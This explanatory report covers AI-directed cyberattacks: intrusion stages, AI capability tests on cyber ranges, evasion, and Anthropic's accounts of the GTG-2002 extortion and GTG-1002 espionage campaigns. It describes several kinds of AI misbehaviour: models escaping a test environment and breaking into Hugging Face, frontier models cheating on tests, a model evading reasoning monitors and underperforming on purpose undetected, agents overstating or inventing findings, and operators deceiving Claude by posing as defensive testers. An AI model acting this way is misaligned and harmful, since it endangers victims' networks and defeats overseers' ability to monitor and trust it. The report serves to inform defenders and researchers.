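# How attackers use AI agents in cyberattacks, and whether it hides their tracks

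## What is an AI-directed cyberattack, and what does it mean to cover its tracks?

An AI-directed cyberattack is an intrusion in which an AI system carries out or coordinates much of the work for a human attacker. An intrusion includes both the unauthorised entry into a computer network and what the intruder does there. The AI system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Attackers first used these models to help with writing and coding. During 2025, some attackers began connecting models to hacking tools and letting the models act. The most prominent case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made public that November. Most of what outsiders know about such attacks comes from threat-intelligence reports, which companies and agencies publish about attackers they have investigated.

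Attackers tried to hide long before they had AI. Those who use a commercial model also have to hide from the company that runs it, which may be able to see the attack as it develops. AI also lets one person do far more inside a network, and more activity tends to leave more traces.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions begin outside the network. The attacker gathers information about the target and sets up what the attack will need, such as servers, web addresses and malicious software. The attacker then gets in by using a stolen password, deceiving an employee with a fake email, or exploiting a flaw in a program that faces the internet. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day if the program's maker does not yet know of it or has not yet fixed it. Once inside, the attacker learns how the network fits together, collects more passwords, gains higher permissions and moves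 from machine to machine until they can reach something valuable. The attack ends in theft or damage. These steps can happen quickly. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, an attacker started with a single stolen developer token, a kind of password for software, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

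Investigators describe these stages using the vocabulary of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started the catalogue in 2013 to document how skilled groups behaved inside Windows networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes "tactics" as attackers' goals and "techniques" as the methods they use to reach them. For example, stealing account names and passwords is a tactic, and there are many techniques for doing it. Version 19, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to April of that year, has 15 tactics and 222 techniques for company networks. The tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion may involve only some of them. The shared vocabulary lets two firms that investigated separate break-ins compare what they found, and lets a defender check which techniques its own monitoring would catch.

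The catalogue lags behind attackers by design because, as MITRE's *Get Started* says, it covers only behaviour that someone has observed in the real world. AI has opened another gap. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified 13,873 actions taken by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Every action fitted an existing entry, but the then-current version 18 had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. The three Anthropic researchers thought this ability set the most dangerous attackers apart. Two attacks can therefore look alike in the catalogue even if a person ran one step by step and software ran the other.

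### Adviser, executor, orchestrator

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, whereas a chatbot only produces text and a person decides what to do with it. Larger operations also need an agent framework, which Guru and colleagues call "scaffolding". This software around the model divides work among agents, runs their tools and stores their results. For example, Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose lead agent split the work of exploring a network among many other agents, which worked in parallel. The group's system kept its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so that each new session could pick up in the middle of the campaign.

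Attackers do not have to write such software themselves. Developers have published free frameworks for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Attackers have adopted one of these frameworks, PentAGI, and Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intrusions that relied on another.

How much the AI does varies widely between attacks, and it helps to separate three roles.

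An AI adviser answers questions while people carry out the break-in. In early 2025, according to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were asking models such as Gemini to help them fix code, research software flaws and develop tools. The models made the groups more productive, but Google judged that the groups mostly failed to get past the safety guardrails or gain any novel offensive ability.

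An executor performs a task that a person has chosen. Anthropic found this pattern among suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The operator, the human who sets the agent's targets and goals, would make a general request, such as retrieving data from a set of victims. The agent then examined the systems, wrote and ran its own scripts, summarised the results and kept going until it had finished. Very often the operators may not have understood the networks they were stealing data from. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

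An orchestrator runs the whole operation, including the choice of what to do next. Google reported the clearest example in November 2026, a system its analysts named exploit_agent. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system monitors security updates to widely used software, infers what flaw each update repaired, and writes and launches an attack on that flaw, all without human involvement. Only two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

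"No person involved" applies only to running the system, not to preparing it. People assembled exploit_agent and gave it access to its models, and one of them left a note in the configuration file telling the user where to enter the access keys. The victims' data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, which looks like a human preference.

A single campaign can also combine these roles. In the Chinese-speaking group's campaign, agents searched for software flaws around the clock while people took a direct part in some of the break-ins. Anthropic writes that AI executed or orchestrated most of the operations in its report, but it chose those cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so the proportion can't be generalized to all attackers.

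### Who directs the attack, and for what

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. In this report's threat model, a person or group directs an AI system to break into computer networks while trying to avoid being detected or identified. In public reports, these attackers are mostly states, criminals and hacktivists.

State operators generally want information. One group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Criminals want money. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, then posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Hacktivists break in for political reasons. In the spring of 2026, one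 French-speaking person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including users' political opinions.

Anthropic's investigators stress that one person could do this. They argue that campaigns of this kind would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. How much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it is usually called uplift. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its estimate relies on investigators' judgement, since nobody can rerun the same campaign without the AI and compare.

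Across the cases in Anthropic's report, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In the Russian case, the human stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions when a workflow needed refining. The Chinese-speaking operators built tools, read the output and took over by hand in certain intrusions. They confined this hands-on work to victims inside China, even though their agents were probing targets around the world. An operator can therefore hand over nearly all the labour and still decide whom to attack and what to do with the proceeds. Because a person makes those choices, the pattern of victims can point investigators to a motive even if software carried out the attack.

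### Three parties to hide from

An attacker who covers their tracks may be hiding from the victim, the company that provides the AI, or the investigators who arrive later. Hiding from one does not guarantee hiding from the others.

Hiding from the victim means getting in and staying in without anyone noticing. Spies need this most, and for the longest time. The Russian group set up its theft of WhatsApp conversations so that the account owners wouldn't notice. An extortionist needs to stay hidden only until the data is stolen, and then has to contact the victim to get paid. Some operators seem to care little about hiding. The autonomous tools in Google's November report left obvious traces, and Otto says they trade stealth for speed.

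An AI provider can close an attacker's account, and its safeguards can block requests. Attackers can try to get around this by using someone else's account. Anthropic says stolen AI credentials give an attacker something to resell, computing power that someone else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the account's owner. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. Anthropic still found and disrupted it, but a provider can report only the cases it catches. Attackers can also avoid providers by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, where its developer can't see how they use it. The builders of exploit_agent connected it to locally hosted models as well as frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time.

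Hiding from investigators means defeating attribution, the work of establishing which person, group or state was behind an attack. exploit_agent's operators have done better at this than at staying unnoticed. Google's analysts obtained their framework from a server the operators had left exposed, and its code contained Russian-language comments, but the analysts did not name a group or a state. A French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate was even more careless, exposing a server's address and the login details of several tools. Anthropic could list three of this person's aliases.

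### Avoiding evidence and destroying it

Attackers can hide their activity in two broad ways, whoever they are hiding it from. They can avoid creating evidence, or at least evidence that stands out, or they can destroy or spoil evidence that already exists. Investigators cannot recover a record that was never made, but a deleted record may survive as a copy elsewhere, and the gap it leaves can itself be a warning.

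Through version 18, the MITRE catalogue put everything attackers do to avoid detection under one heading, defence evasion. Version 19 split this into Stealth, which MITRE defines as hiding one's actions and "appearing as normal behavior", and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking security tools so that defenders "can't see or trust what's happening". The split is close to the distinction between avoiding and destroying evidence, but not identical, since an attacker who disables a security tool mainly prevents future records and may leave the old ones intact. Guru and colleagues used version 18, so their total for defence evasion includes both attackers who tried to hide their activity and attackers who tried to break security tools.

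### The records an intrusion leaves

Investigators rely mainly on three kinds of record. System logs show which programs started on a machine, which files someone opened, changed or deleted, and which jobs someone scheduled. Network records show which machines connected to each other and when, how much data passed between them and sometimes what the data contained. Account records show who signed in and what permissions they had. MITRE lists all three, along with application logs, among the types of data defenders can use for detection. Investigators compare the records because one kind alone can mislead. For example, if a thief signs in with an employee's password, the account record may look ordinary, but the network record may show that the connection came from an unfamiliar place.

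An AI-directed attack can produce further records outside the victim's network. The model's provider may have a record of the operator's requests and what the model did in reply, and Anthropic's case studies draw on what it could see of such activity. The agent framework also has files, where agents that work for days need to store their targets, findings and stolen passwords. Anyone who finds these files has an inventory of the operation. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model avoids the provider's records but still has the framework's files. Google found exploit_agent's code and its victims' data on the same server.

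Good records can show what happened in an attack without showing who was responsible. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught an AI agent inside its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events without learning whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, and they had broken out and tried to get the answers to the test. California has since sued OpenAI over this and other incidents (Smalley, 2026). Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so the case does not fit a threat model that assumes a human operator picks the target.

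## What can current AI models do in an intrusion, and where do they fail?

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. Such tests are the clearest public evidence of what an AI agent can do in an intrusion, because the testers know what help the model had and count its failures too. By late 2026, the best models could find unknown flaws in widely used software, turn them into working attacks and take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help. They still failed at most of the harder challenges involving real products. In a rare test that scored evasion separately, the newest model succeeded about half the time, no better than the model before it.

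### How the tests work

Testers mainly use narrow tasks and cyber ranges. A narrow task tests one skill, such as finding the flaw in a program. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack, which involves planning, carrying out dozens of steps and recovering when one fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs both kinds of test on leading models, sometimes before release.

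The scores often come from models tested without their safeguards. For its newest range, Zero Energy, AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect public use. An ordinary customer would meet far more resistance. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra into helping with hacking, the model refuses 91.5% of requests. The scores better indicate what an attacker could do after getting past such protections.

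AISI found that all five frontier models it examined took banned shortcuts in its cyber tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI later asked the models about this, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. An attacker doesn't care whether an agent takes the intended route, but a shortcut may exist only in the test, so a high score is more convincing if the testers have also checked how the model got it.

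### Finding flaws and turning them into attacks

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level narrow tasks. A year later, AISI measured a 73% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4% on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. But capture-the-flag tasks like these are built to be solvable, and real software may not contain a usable flaw.

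Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI on a harder evaluation. Its FrontierCyber suite uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared route to a solution. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a new flaw or work out how to use a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of the 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, solved 34.

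The newer model's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges Irregular rated Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Irregular bases these ratings on predicted difficulty, and they appear to be only a rough guide, since the model scored higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days along the way. One, in a widely used database system, would have let an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it. Another let a phone app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in the part of a common browser that runs code from websites. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines such code, so a complete attack on an ordinary browser would have needed a second flaw to escape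 the sandbox.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and some tests measure only the second. In one of these, ExploitBench, testers give the model a flaw and the model has to develop a complete working attack on it, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best models now do very well at this when the flaw is old. GPT-6 Astra's score on an exploit benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which draws on OpenAI's figures.

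One likely explanation is that the model's training data included the old flaws or published attacks on them. If so, the 39% better indicates how the model would handle a flaw that nobody has written about. The 100% still matters for organisations that are slow to install updates, because attackers can use old flaws against them.

GPT-6 Astra's results show a similar contrast. It succeeded every time on Irregular's short, well-defined tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved only 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges. The model is much less dependable when it has to search a real product without knowing whether there is anything to find.

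OpenAI and Irregular describe the overall result differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale for cyber capability. OpenAI takes this to mean that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing every step. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both descriptions can be true, since many well-protected systems are not fully hardened.

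### Moving through a network

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test how far a model can get once it is inside a network. The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines, with a planted route for the model to find. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, and the model again starts with access to the network.

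In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports. A later version of the same model did better within weeks, and AISI pointed out that capability can jump without a new model release. AISI published its Zero Energy results eight months after the first completion of The Last Ones.

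| Range | Results published | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
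| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research zones, with protections that include a dedicated workstation for administrators. Nobody planted a way in, and the models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone.

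Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both reached the goal in every run they finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

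A set-up mistake made the task easier: the models began with no login details, but they could reach more of the internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

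Other features of the range make it hard to apply the result directly to a real company. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. The range also had no cloud systems or real users. Most companies have both, which would give an attacker more ways in but also more to navigate. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better agent framework, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve performance.

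GPT-6 Astra was less consistent on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish, including planning and recovering from failures. It succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before either Astra model came out, the public benchmark *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested frontier systems on several simulated networks and found that they completed a meaningful share of the tasks but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". The Astra models have since been reliable on one hardened network, but GPT-6 Astra's 59% average suggests that this reliability doesn't extend to every kind of attack.

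In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy fit this pattern of rapid change, since it was released only about two months before GPT-6 Astra. However, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

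### Acting without being noticed

Few of these tests measure stealth. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy is more realistic because its machines run endpoint protection, software that automatically blocks or reports suspicious activity. But it has no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack, and a model that reached the goal could succeed however many warnings it caused.

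This matters because an alert is useful mainly if someone acts on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, and in that time a staffed security team might have disconnected a machine or reset a stolen password. The model might also have behaved more cautiously if it had faced a response. Zero Energy doesn't show which side would have won. Hugging Face did catch OpenAI's models in July, but one case can't establish how often defenders would succeed.

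Irregular's short tasks are unusual because they include a category for evasion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time in that category and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model was not noticeably better at hiding, although it was better at breaking in. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in the other two categories, network attacks and work on software flaws.

The evasion score comes from a small sample, because Irregular divided only 22 tasks among the three categories. A 52% score also doesn't mean a 52% chance of escaping a real security team, which can combine several kinds of record and keep looking for days. Still, the lack of improvement is notable because nearly every other score rose. One possible reason is that an agent can see at once whether an attack worked, but usually cannot see whether a defender noticed. This would make evasion harder to practise in training and to correct during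 an intrusion.

OpenAI has tested another kind of concealment, in which a model tries to hide from the company's own monitors, which read the reasoning it writes out as it works. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade these monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. It could also deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught. It was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

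These results concern hiding from an AI company, and most come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. They do not show that the model can hide from a victim's security team, which monitors activity on machines and networks and never sees the model's reasoning. They also make capability harder to measure, because a model that can deliberately underperform without being detected could seem less dangerous than it is. OpenAI has not reported that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed in its cyber tests.

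### How errors add up over a long attack

A small error rate at each step becomes a large one over a whole intrusion. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

At 99% per step, the chance of finishing rises to 82%. At 80% per step, it falls to about 1%.

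To complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, a model would need an average success rate of about 96.3% per step, and about 98.4% to complete them in 6 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview therefore doubled its completions with the equivalent of a gain of about two percentage points per step. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but such small gains help explain why agents can seem to go suddenly from failing at long attacks to completing them.

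An unreliable agent can still be profitable if it attacks many targets. At a 36% success rate, an attacker who tried 100 similar organisations would expect to succeed against about 36 of them. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, each success would cost about $470. Even an agent that succeeds at 80% of steps would complete about 12 intrusions in 1,000 attempts. A criminal who does not mind which company pays may accept those odds, but they are much less useful to a spy who needs files from one particular ministry, especially if a failed attempt alerts the ministry.

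This calculation assumes that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at the next, which is rarely true in real intrusions. An agent that has misunderstood the network may fail at several steps for the same reason, and one that has stolen an administrator's password may find all the later steps easier. Outcomes can also be linked across targets. If 100 companies use the same well-protected product, an agent that cannot get past it may fail against all of them.

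Retries can greatly improve the agent's chance of finishing. If it can try each failed step once more, with the same 95% chance, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 36% to about 95%. If it instead has to start again from the beginning, three full attempts give it a 74% chance of finishing at least once. The agent cannot retry after some failures, for example if it crashes the system it needs or locks the account it is using. Some steps may also be beyond the model's ability, in which case retrying helps little.

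Retries also create more activity for a defender to notice, and the risk of detection compounds in the same way. If each action had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would be about 18% over 20 actions and about 63% over 100. The 1% is illustrative, since the published range tests do not provide a real figure. Success on an undefended network can therefore be misleading, because the agent can keep trying until something works, with nobody there to stop it.

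### How far open-weight models trail

Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own systems, have the highest published scores. An attacker who wants to avoid the developer's monitoring can use an open-weight model, but it will be less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. By this measure, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

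The strongest open-weight model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old by then. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of the 32 steps and then stalled. The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on narrow tasks and did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had itself been below the frontier.

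Compared with closed models, both models therefore did worse on long attacks than on single problems. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. The difference matters because an attacker might make up for poor planning by guiding the agent, but could not easily supply a skill that neither had.

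Open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI measures each run in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if the cheaper model has some chance of succeeding, and they add very little if it stalls at the same obstacle each time.

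If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the strongest models, as AISI's figures suggest, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra would be available to download between January and April 2027. However, AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and those jumps could widen the gap again. AISI's first Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they offer no direct comparison with an open-weight model on a hardened network.

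## How did the first publicly reported AI-run attacks work?

Attackers were using AI agents against real organisations in the summer of 2025, months before any model completed one of AISI's simulated networks. People directed the agents, so the agents didn't have to manage a whole attack alone. Anthropic investigated two of these operations and published accounts of them that August and November. In the first, a criminal used Claude to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. In the second, a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used Claude for most of the hands-on work in a spying campaign. Many security specialists doubted the second account, mainly because Anthropic published little that they could check.

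### A one-person extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers the extortion case, which the company labelled GTG-2002. The attacker worked through Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Claude write code and run commands. The attacker set out preferred methods in a file of standing instructions. Within those preferences, Claude helped decide how to get into each network, what to steal and how to word the threats. Security researchers call this "vibe hacking" because the attacker describes a goal and leaves much of the detail to the AI.

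The attacker seems to have targeted whichever vulnerable organisations they could find. Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that let employees connect to a company's network from outside, looking for weak ones. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Inside their networks, Claude identified the most important servers, collected passwords and advised on gaining higher permissions. It also wrote malware meant to get past security programs, and tried again when early versions failed.

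This attacker threatened to publish victims' files, rather than encrypting them and charging to unlock them as ransomware gangs traditionally do. The files included patients' records, bank details, social security numbers and export-controlled defence documents. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim. Most demands were for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, due within 48 to 72 hours, and a few were higher. The ransom notes cited the victim's finances and the regulations it might have broken by losing the data. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or threatening the individuals named in it.

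Much of this is clerical work rather than hacking, but one person would need a long time to read the accounts of 17 organisations and write a tailored threat to each. Anthropic concluded that a single operator with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team. Its evidence is incomplete, because it does not say how many victims paid, and the ransom notes and plans it published are simulated examples.

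Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a program, called a classifier, to flag similar operations. It also gave its partners technical indicators, traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own records.

### A framework for spying

The extortionist still directed the work closely, but the spying group, GTG-1002, built a system that could run for hours at a time without human involvement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage did not clearly separate attempted attacks from successful ones. For example, CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous'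 AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches.

The group's framework connected Claude Code to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. It split each attack into small tasks for several Claude agents, and an attack could continue over several days. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators pretended to be doing defensive tests for legitimate security companies and hid the wider purpose of the tasks.

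Anthropic divides the campaign into six stages:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| Exploring | Mapped several targets' systems at once and looked for weak points | Gave little or no guidance |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote, tested and launched attacks on them | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
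| Spreading | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Stealing | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Recording | Wrote up the systems, passwords and stolen data | Used the notes to resume work or pass it to a colleague |

The operator spent little time on approvals. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates in its shorter public summary that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

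People made the decisions that would be hardest to reverse, such as whether to start an attack, use stolen passwords or remove data. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that, in the attack on one victim, Claude changed its approach when it encountered unexpected systems, and it compressed tens of thousands of internal records for removal. A person then directed the final download. The human role in the theft was therefore somewhat larger than the public summary had suggested when it described data leaving "with minimal human supervision".

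Other teams may also have used Claude's notes. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to additional teams after the first had collected the intelligence it wanted. In the database example, Claude had also created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. Closing the group's Claude accounts would therefore stop the agents but might not remove the intruders, and victims would still have to find and close the ways back in.

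### How Anthropic noticed

Each task could look like ordinary security work on its own, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained. Its investigators spent the next ten days establishing the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and shared their findings with the authorities. They relied heavily on Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

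In response to the operation, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on a system for spotting autonomous attacks earlier. The group had broken into several organisations before Anthropic noticed it. In its report, Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active before September, or whether any of the victims had noticed the intruders themselves, so it is hard to judge how well the campaign was hidden.

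### When agents report things that aren't true

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check every result it claimed. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but did not publish an error rate.

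False reports from AI agents hurt attackers more in a real intrusion than in most tests. A capture-the-flag exercise exposes a false claim of success at once, but a real network has no such built-in check. If one agent wrongly reports that a password opens a server, other agents may plan their next steps around access they do not have, and someone eventually has to work out what went wrong. Failed sign-ins can also alert the victim. If the attackers are spies, a reported "secret" that is already public has no intelligence value to them.

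This helps explain why the group's approvals mattered so much. They let people decide how much risk to take and gave them a chance to catch false findings before the framework acted on them. But an operator who spends only a few minutes on several hours of the framework's work cannot check everything, so more autonomy may let more errors through.

Other investigators have seen agents fall short in different ways. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* recounts that in October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a suspected China-linked group was using language models. Its evidence included the speed and variety of the group's campaigns and some "nonsensical decisions", so the errors helped investigators recognise that AI was involved. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a later campaign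 in which an agent searched for targets and launched attacks unaided, but the confirmed impact came from flaws that the attacker exploited manually.

Attackers have since tried to automate some of the checking. One Russian-speaking extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 cases used a system that tested each reported way of getting in before adding it to the results. Such testing can catch a password that does not work, but it helps less with deciding whether a stolen document is valuable, because there is no simple test for that.

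### The missing evidence

Critics objected to the November report within days, and some attacked Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how people see its models, but that doesn't settle whether the attack happened as described.

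The lack of technical indicators was a more substantial complaint. A security specialist who writes as djnn argued that a threat-intelligence report should help other organisations find the same attacker in their own networks. Such reports normally list web addresses, file fingerprints, the tools used and the matching entries in the MITRE catalogue. The Stack reports that Anthropic published none of these and that djnn concluded little of its account was verifiable. The researcher Kevin Beaumont also criticised the missing indicators. The security blog mbgsec (2025) added that Anthropic shared no code or records of network traffic, yet described the attackers' approach clearly enough for a capable hacker to reproduce it.

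Anthropic had told affected organisations and the authorities what it knew. This would have helped the victims it had identified, but victims it had missed could not use the public report to search for the intruders, and outside researchers could not use it to test Anthropic's conclusions.

Some of the missing detail has since been published. Guru and colleagues matched the campaign to 30 techniques in the MITRE catalogue and described the main steps of one intrusion. MITRE now has its own entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which lists what Claude did technique by technique. But every technique in the entry cites the same reference, so the entry makes the account easier to use without independently confirming it. In its 2026 report, Anthropic published indicators for several newer cases, including the addresses that some attackers had used. This is closer to what the critics had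 asked for, but it doesn't let anyone check the 2025 campaign.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

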